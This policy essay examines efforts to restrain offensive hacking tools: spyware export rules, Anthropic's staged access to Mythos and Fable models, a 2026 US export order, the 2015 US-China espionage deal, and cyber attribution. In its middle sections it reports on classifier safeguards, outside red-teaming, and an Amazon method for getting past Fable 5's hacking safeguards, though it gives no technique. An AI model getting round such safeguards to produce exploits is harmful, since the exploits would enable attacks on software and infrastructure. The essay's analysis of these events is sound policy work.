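Governments have already tried to control who can buy hacking tools. Spyware is software that secretly reads a phone's messages or switches on its microphone, and private companies sell it to police forces and intelligence services that cannot build their own. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. Most countries that use these tools have limited oversight of them, according to Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*.

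France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb this trade. Their April 2025 conference in Paris drew 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), and produced a voluntary code of practice for states. The code had 25 signatories at first and 27 by July 2026.

*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, which the UK government published in 2025, recommends that governments license exports of intrusion tools only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose. Governments should also record who authorises their own use of the tools and have an independent body review that use. They should identify ways to punish people and companies that profit from misuse, such as prosecution, financial restrictions and travel bans. But they need only explore "opportunities" to exclude irresponsible vendors from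 public contracts or to deter former government hackers from misusing their skills. The signatories expected AI to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to regulate.

The United States had already gone further. It put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021. In 2024 it began refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware and froze the assets of people and companies behind Predator, a rival product. The results were mixed. Much of Predator's server network became inactive that year, but researchers found new servers within months. Panagiotopoulos reports concern that NSO could use the Pall Mall Process to rehabilitate itself and get the sanctions eased, which suggests that they have hurt the company. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, argues that spyware firms find such measures harder to evade when governments coordinate them. It is much harder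 to tell whether fewer journalists and dissidents have had their phones hacked, because neither the vendors nor their customers publish figures.

The process also leaves out much of the market. Israel and India, where several vendors are based, have not joined. The companies that take part, such as NCC Group and Thales, do not sell the tools that cause the most concern, according to The Record. Government action could also push the trade underground, according to Lawfare. On 11 November 2026 fourteen governments adopted guidelines for the companies, as Martin reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (2026). The guidelines say vendors should vet their customers and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but vendors face no penalty if they don't. The United States backed the guidelines, while human rights groups said they fell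 short, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, argues that states should work towards a binding framework.

One reason for these weak results is that governments are the vendors' main customers. Alexandra Paulus of SWP, a German research institute, told Panagiotopoulos that governments with modest intelligence agencies consider the tools important to national security and are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism. Most customers of AI companies, by contrast, want help with ordinary work, so these companies can turn hackers away and still make money.

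### Project Glasswing and staged access

Staged access means giving a capable model first to vetted defenders and only later, or never, to the public. The main example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 when it decided not to make its Mythos Preview model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

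These organisations could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test systems by simulating attacks on them. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, and partners were to share what they learned where they could.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it received the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also gained access, according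 to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards against hacking. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without these safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests to Fable 5. When a classifier detects a request for an exploit, for instance, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to help spot attacks spread over many requests.

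The safeguards mostly held up in early tests. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

Since August, business customers have been able to use some of Mythos 5's abilities without controlling the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but gives the customer no way to ask for an exploit. In October Anthropic opened direct access to many more people in three tiers, on terms set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

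| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

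Applicants to the lowest tier prove their identity and describe their security work. The higher tiers also require background checks and evidence such as professional certificates. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage are off limits in every tier. OpenAI has a similar system and gave vetted researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

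### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

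Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and a report of their work had reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them could reproduce the single exploit. If so, the government forced a model off the market for something its competitors could also do, although this evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it.

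Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

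The weakest point was the claim that using a model remotely counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, not its trained parameters. The government could reply that a rival can train an imitation on large numbers of answers, which is called distillation. But the same regulations exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

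On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

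Some users still had no access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that only approved American users could use the model in mid-July. Even without a formal order, officials had kept much of their influence over who received it.

### Defenders and countries left outside

Restrictions can leave defenders exposed. In June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes a security researcher who studies leading models to learn what attacks to expect. The researcher feared that limits on American models would leave defenders less able to do this as Chinese models improve.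 Another researcher, quoted by the R Street Institute, said the June order had "scored an own goal against us".

Advocates can answer that giving access to a small group protects many people if its members maintain widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing can install the fix. A public release without safeguards would have given attackers the same model at once, and they could have used it before defenders installed any fixes. The October tiers also weaken the objection, since an individual researcher can now apply for access and expect an answer within days.

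This is a good answer for widely used software, but a hospital with a badly configured network needs someone to examine that network. Time is also short, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and open-weight models would spread the capability further. A restriction gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how much they repair before it ends.

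Other governments also worry that Washington can cut them off. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the June order showed how one state can abruptly reorganise access to these models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American customers lost access too, which supports this reading, but the motive makes little difference to a European utility whose security tools stop working. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger together. They could, for example, jointly negotiate guaranteed access for their emergency response teams, though a future American government could break the guarantee.

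China has no access that could be withdrawn. Glasswing included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Being excluded gives China another reason to build its own equivalent. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

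### Companies and governments as their own judges

Anthropic designs the safeguards, reports how well they work, decides who may use a model without them and earns money from the model. Outside testers provide some check, and American and British government bodies examined Fable 5 before its release. But their work did not prevent the dispute in June, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

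Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the current proposal, they would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides disagreed mainly about the first two criteria. But those drafting it also sell AI models or access to them.

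Governments have not been more predictable in deciding who gets access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary review system and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Rozenshtein argues that if officials are to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Advocates of restriction need such a law, because without one access depends on a company's discretion or an official's unexplained letter.

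Sceptics can add that governments will restrict everyone except themselves. The Pall Mall Process covers tools that states buy but not those their own agencies build. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, told Panagiotopoulos that the process amounts to "an embrace of use". The June order applied to foreign nationals and did not limit what American agencies could do with the models, despite reports of the National Security Agency's offensive use of Mythos.

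Advocates can concede all this and still defend restricting access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left five recognised nuclear powers with their weapons, yet it probably kept other countries from building their own. Fewer capable attackers should likewise mean fewer attacks and accidents, even if the strongest states keep hacking. But the treaty also offered the other countries help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks. Countries denied access to hacking models have no comparable bargain. Guaranteed access to patches and defensive tools could provide one. Without it, these countries have little reason to respect the restriction and a strong reason to build or buy their own models.

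## Whether agreed rules have changed what states do

Supporters and sceptics of the UN norms disagree about AI agents largely because they disagree about whether the norms have changed how states hack. If the norms have, similar promises about agents are worth negotiating. But it is hard to tell, because governments keep their hacking secret.

Publicly known operations are not a representative sample, because careless hackers get caught more often than careful ones, and organisations with good security notice intruders that others miss. Counting rules also change. EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, has recorded more operations since early 2023, but Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attribute part of the increase to broader criteria for inclusion. A fall in detected intrusions could mean either that hackers have stopped or that they have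 learned to hide.

Even a perfect count would not show what states would have done without the rule. The usual remedy is to compare conduct before and after a promise, or conduct the promise covers with conduct it does not cover. This is difficult with the UN norms, which apply to every state and prohibit some things that few states were doing. The promise the United States and China made in September 2015 is a better test because it had a clear date, two parties and one forbidden practice, and a security company had records of Chinese intrusions going back to early 2013.

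### The 2015 promise on commercial espionage

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the theft was meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. No Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security, according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021).

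The promise left a lot of espionage untouched. Both leaders tacitly accepted that spying for national security would continue, and neither explained how to distinguish it from commercial spying. Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might not count as commercial. The promise also didn't cover hackers acting without their government's knowledge. According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone in a country of 1.3 billion people (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

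Under the agreement, each government was to respond promptly when the other asked for information about malicious activity, and senior officials were to meet twice a year to review the quality of the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in such theft, and that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against China. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's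 highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Obama kept the threat in place after the deal, saying at the press conference that he would use sanctions against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively".

China soon made similar promises to other countries, including Britain, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20 adopted almost the same wording.

### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence of what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and identified 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and the rest were in 25 other countries.

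FireEye also plotted how many intrusions were active each month. There were 60 in February 2013, according to Segal and Laskai. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of over 90%. These figures must count intrusions in progress, because 60 new break-ins a month would have exceeded the total of 262 within five months.

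The timing is evidence against crediting the agreement with the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid bad publicity. Intrusions also continued after the agreement, with 13 of the groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one American technology company, the hackers collected data about navigation software and compressed it, probably to take it out of the network.

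The data are also limited because FireEye saw mostly what happened to its own customers and to victims who hired it. It counted break-ins at public and private organisations whatever the motive, so the chart does not isolate the kind of espionage the two leaders had renounced. FireEye acknowledged that some stolen data could serve military and commercial ends equally well, and that it could not classify such thefts without knowing how the thieves used the data.

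### Why the intrusions fell and then returned

One explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces. At the end of 2015 he placed military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, and commercial spying may have moved from the PLA, whose hackers were easy to notice, to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have gained a diplomatic advantage by promising a change it had already planned. The new force was created too late to explain why a decline began in mid-2014, although Xi had begun to centralise control over cyber policy in February 2014.

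Xi's anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better, since it was under way by early 2013. It targeted people who used state resources for their own ends, and some hackers apparently did. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, some of the groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones, and may have been building their own economic power. FireEye's 262 cases include a theft from a private Chinese conglomerate. Xi therefore had a reason to control these groups regardless of what he promised Obama.

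A third possibility is that part of the decline was only apparent because the hackers were hiding better, though concealment is unlikely to explain all of it. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that a senior Justice Department official agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools against chemical companies for two years, while another apparently stopped attacking American organisations but carried on in Taiwan, India and Japan. Segal also cites the security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. If Chinese hackers had simply become harder to detect, they should have become less visible in Russia as well.

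American pressure probably mattered, although exposure alone seems to have achieved little. In February 2013 investigators publicly traced years of corporate theft to a specific PLA unit, yet more intrusions were active 14 months later. The decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014, the first American charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking. The timing may be a coincidence, because much else was changing in China at the time. Still, pressure and domestic reform can explain why the decline began. The agreement came later, so at most it deepened or prolonged the decline.

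The improvement did not last. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite navigation company Trimble. In July 2018 the head of American counterintelligence said the agreement had produced only a "lull", according to Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America’s Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018). In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*.

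Some analysts doubted that China had clearly broken its promise. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, published in April 2018, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously violated the terms, and attributed this to the terms' ambiguity. A ban defined by purpose is hard to enforce because a victim can often find out what the hackers took but rarely why.

Segal and Laskai give worsening relations as one reason commercial hacking returned. After the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, Beijing may have felt that it had little left to gain from complying. Burke adds that Xi may have considered the promise a personal one to Obama. The norm affected China's conduct for a while, but The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* found nothing in the usual explanations to suggest that China had come to see private companies as illegitimate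 targets.

### The infrastructure norm and Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had broken into the networks of three regional electricity companies months earlier through emails with infected attachments, and had stolen the passwords employees used to reach the control systems. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored power within about six hours, partly by closing breakers by hand at the substations. On 17 December 2016, malware blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by sending commands directly to equipment in a substation.

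In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over these and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility. If the charges are correct, Russia violated norm (f), on critical infrastructure, within months of helping to draft it.

The norm's wording offers Russia little defence. The hackers plainly meant to interrupt the supply, so Russia could rely only on the exception for attacks that the law of armed conflict permits. There had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, but Russia denied being a party to it, so it could hardly claim a party's rights. The companies also served areas far from the front.

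More recent attacks have hit countries that are not at war. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes how Russian-linked hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in April 2025 and released water for several hours. On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked many Polish energy sites at once, but the defenders stopped them. Rottinger and colleagues link this attack to Sandworm, the GRU group widely blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts. Norm (f) covers activity that damages or impairs infrastructure but does not mention attempts, so Poland would have a stronger complaint under it if its defences had failed.

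### Volt Typhoon and access kept for later

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. According to CSIS, it has entered American energy, water and communications networks without causing any outages. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly logged in through real accounts and used tools already on the machines, so defenders had little malware to find. Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, the group aims to disrupt these systems if China invades Taiwan. China denies involvement.

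As worded, norm (f) does not cover this or other dormant access. The United States could argue that a water company's operations are impaired if it has to rebuild its systems to remove an intruder, but the norm would then protect only companies that had discovered the intrusion. The United States could also call the access a threat of force, which the UN Charter forbids. But a threat normally has to be communicated, and Volt Typhoon was trying to stay hidden. Governments that consider every such intrusion a violation of sovereignty can show that the activity is unlawful, but they would still have to show damage or impairment to establish a breach of the norm.

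China would clearly break the norm only if it used the access. By then the two countries might well be at war, and the law of armed conflict permits some attacks on infrastructure. So the norm is weakest in the years before a war, when a promise to stay out of power grids would be most useful.

The absence of outages doesn't show that the norms work either, since China would gain little from causing a blackout in peacetime and would lose its access. The United States may not be eager to close this gap, since Trump has acknowledged that it hacks China too.

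### How severe state attacks have been

A few well-known cases may not represent state hacking as a whole. The second version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, contains 433 publicly known incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Espionage accounts for 61%, simple disruption for 28%, and attacks that degrade or destroy systems for 10.7%. The researchers rated severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths. Few incidents scored five or six and none scored higher, although the period includes NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017.

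Below that ceiling, severity may have risen. The dataset has 115 incidents at level four, 117% more than the previous version. These figures imply that the share of incidents at that level rose from about 20% to 27%. Destructive attacks hardly increased. Valeriano and Jensen, two of the researchers behind the dataset, wrote in a 2019 Cato Institute paper that such attacks made up 14.8% of 272 operations up to 2016, or about 40. The later version's percentage implies about 46. But the researchers rebuilt the dataset between versions, so some of these differences may reflect changes in how they collected and classified incidents.

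More recent figures, on a different scale, show no clear trend. Rottinger and colleagues found that the average intensity of operations against EU members fell from 2.8 in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025. That average excludes the Norwegian dam, because Norway is not in the EU, and barely reflects the Polish attack, because it failed. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* reports a worldwide average of 3.24 in the third quarter of 2025 and 3.13 in the fourth, both above the historical average. Over 69% of the Russian operations in the 2025 review had a disruptive element, up from 55% a year earlier.

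Norms are the least convincing explanation for the lack of very severe attacks. Such attacks were already rare in the 15 years before states agreed on the norms, and these figures show no general decline in severity afterwards.

There is better evidence that destructive hacking has been of limited use. Only 11 of the 272 operations that Valeriano and Jensen studied won even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats. Their larger dataset added more than 160 incidents but almost no new concessions, for a total of about 12, or 2.8% of incidents. Destroying a network also ends any chance to spy on it. But concessions are a narrow measure of usefulness, since an attack like Stuxnet can delay a rival's weapons programme without winning any concession from its government.

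It is harder to tell whether fear of retaliation restrains states. Victims responded to only 89 of the 272 operations with a cyber operation of their own within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, so attackers have little to fear from cyber retaliation. The data cannot show whether a government would respond with military force to an attack far worse than any so far. Attackers' choice of targets suggests that they consider that risk. The blackouts hit Ukraine, which had no allies bound by treaty to defend it, and China has not used its access to American infrastructure. But the attempted attack on Poland, a NATO member, suggests that this fear may not be a reliable deterrent.

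Destructive cyberattacks are probably rare because they are of limited use to states, and the worst have probably not happened because states fear a military response. AI agents mainly threaten the first of these restraints.

### The conditions for compliance and AI agents

China's temporary compliance with the 2015 agreement went with four conditions that norm (f) largely lacks.

| Condition | 2015 agreement | Norm (f) on infrastructure | AI hacking agents |
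|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | One kind of theft, though with a blurred boundary | Broad, and each state decides what is critical | Possible for specific behaviour, such as self-spreading |
| Two parties | The United States and China | All UN members | The two countries are talking, but many others can use agents |
| Credible penalty | Officials had prepared sanctions | No prompt penalty for the Ukrainian blackouts | No agreed penalty |
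| Practice the violator could do without | Partly: some theft served private interests | Not if a state expects a war | Not for agents in general, but probably for uncontrolled ones |

Because the two cases differ in all four respects, comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. The 2015 agreement provides better evidence. Intrusions began to fall before the ban and returned while its wording and parties stayed the same. Both shifts came after a change in how much China stood to lose by hacking or gain by stopping. This suggests that the penalty mattered most, although commercial spying may have moved to another ministry, which could also explain part of the pattern.

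Efforts to restrain AI hacking agents most clearly lack a credible penalty. In 2015 China made a concession to protect a summit. But American officials have now paused sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks to protect a trade deal, so a threat to punish China for a reckless AI agent would be hard to believe.

A deal between the United States and China would also cover less of the problem than their 2015 deal did. Burke cites some estimates that China was then responsible for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage. But Russian spies and ordinary criminals already use AI agents. The two countries could still agree on limits for their own agencies and companies, but those limits would not bind most potential attackers.

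China could give up some commercial theft without losing much, because stolen designs were a poor substitute for innovation and some of the thieves were stealing for their own gain. Few governments will find AI agents as easy to give up, and Dubber and Lazar expect the agents to appeal especially to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

A ban limited to self-spreading agents comes closer to meeting the conditions. Governments could accept it and still spy, and investigators could detect a violation without proving its purpose, which the 2015 agreement required. The United States and China would still have to decide in advance how to punish a violation and accept the cost to their own trade.

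## Whether attacks can be traced and answered

A threat of punishment restrains a state only if the victims can work out who attacked them. Investigators often can trace hackers, even though hackers send their commands through other people's computers. But investigations take a long time, rely partly on secret evidence and have no agreed standard of proof.

### From machine to sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels. Investigators ask how the intrusion worked (technical), what kind of attacker carried it out (operational), and who was responsible and why (strategic). These levels roughly match the search for a machine, an operator and a sponsor. Investigators move back and forth between the levels as new facts change their theories.

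Investigators usually start the search for the machine on the victim's network, with an internet address, a suspicious file or behaviour that matches an earlier intrusion. To compare files, they compute a hash, a short string of characters that stays the same as long as the file does. They also look for the servers that sent the attackers' commands. A rented server is especially useful, because the company that owns it may have registration details and logs. Attackers tend to reuse servers and code to save effort, which lets investigators link one intrusion to another. Stuxnet and the espionage program Duqu shared important code that was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably sure that the same people had written both.

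Investigators identify operators by studying their habits and mistakes. According to the American indictment of 2014, the five Chinese officers switched off their control systems at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. Personal slips are more convincing evidence, because working hours are easy to fake. Also in 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect a hacker who called himself "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had an online photo album with a folder named "office". The pictures showed military hats and the headquarters of a PLA unit, which the researcher located in Shanghai.

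The sponsor is the hardest to identify, because malware rarely contains orders or motives. Investigators need other sources, such as intercepted calls between the people who planned the operation. In Moonlight Maze, an espionage campaign discovered in 1998, American investigators combined data from the hacked networks with intercepted communications, human sources, and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to Russia with reasonable certainty. Few private companies can gather such evidence, so Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. In *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, Banks also finds that better technology has made machines easier to trace, but naming the responsible state remains difficult.

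### Frequent, slow and disputed

Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, calls attribution "far from impossible" and notes that in 2017 Western governments began accusing other states more often, and more often jointly. Attackers therefore cannot rely on staying anonymous, though the share of attacks that investigators solve is unknown because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed.

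Governments can take a long time to publicly blame a state for an attack. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in June 2016, and the American government did so in October 2016. American prosecutors charged Russian intelligence officers in July 2018, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand accused Russia too in October 2018. Companies are usually faster and publish more technical detail, partly because a good report attracts customers. Governments have to protect their sources, and the public expects them to follow an accusation with sanctions or some other response.

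Secrecy also makes accusations easier to reject. *Cyber Attrition*, an article in The Cyber Defense Review, recounts that after the United States blamed China for stealing records from its Office of Personnel Management in 2015, China called speculation about its involvement neither "responsible nor scientific". There is no agreed standard for what counts as responsible and scientific evidence. Eichensehr warns that if governments don't set one, detailed company reports may lead the public to expect more proof than governments want to release.

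Some accusations are wrong. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the United States traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, call this misidentification. A victim can also miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed Stuxnet's damage on faulty parts and incompetent engineers, or raise a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database, which turned out to be a test that the party's Michigan branch had ordered.

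### The false flag at the 2018 Olympics

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, malware called Olympic Destroyer wiped files on computers connected with the Games. Some security companies saw similarities to the work of Chinese groups and of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

The best clue was the Rich header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files. Microsoft's programming tools add this hidden record to the programs they build, listing the tools used. The header was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both programs.

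Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky had access to an affected server in a hotel. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the attackers' motives and some of their methods did not fit Lazarus, so the analysts checked the header again. The header indicated that the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, from the 1990s, according to Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built almost identical code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the original header from the Lazarus program.

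The analysts also found another version of the file-wiping program, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. It had a genuine header and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

This cleared one suspect but did not identify the attacker. American authorities blamed Russia's GRU, which they said had also used North Korean internet addresses. Britain formally blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE). North Korea was a convenient state to imitate because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate a state that attacks often and is easy to recognise, so a perfect match with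 a notorious group deserves extra suspicion.

### Why no international body names attackers

An independent body could in principle settle such disputes. Eichensehr describes three proposals, which differ mainly in the role they give to states. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states that would agree on who was responsible and settle the resulting disputes. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a body of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a 2017 study sponsored by Microsoft, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a consortium without states.

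States have the best evidence about who is behind an attack, but also the strongest reasons to misuse a body set up to trace attacks. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, RAND left states out because they rely on information they won't share, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. But without states, the body would lose the intercepted messages and human sources that often identify a sponsor. It could probably trace machines and some operators, but in the hardest cases it couldn't identify the sponsor.

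If a body included every state and worked by consensus, the accused government could block its findings. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* describes the same limit on the UN's responses to malicious operations. Any new body would also need time and money to build its skills and reputation.

Eichensehr sees advantages in having many companies and governments investigate separately, as they do now. They can check each other's work, and people who distrust one may believe another. In the Olympic case, a Russian company cleared North Korea of an attack that Western governments later attributed to Russia. Investigators could also adopt some of RAND's conditions for credibility, such as a transparent method and independent review, without waiting for a new institution.

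### How likely punishment must be

A simple model shows how reliable attribution must be to deter attacks. Let p be the chance that a victim identifies and punishes the attacker, c the harm the punishment does to the attacker, and g the attacker's gain. The attacker holds back if p × c is greater than g. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar condition from a longer model.

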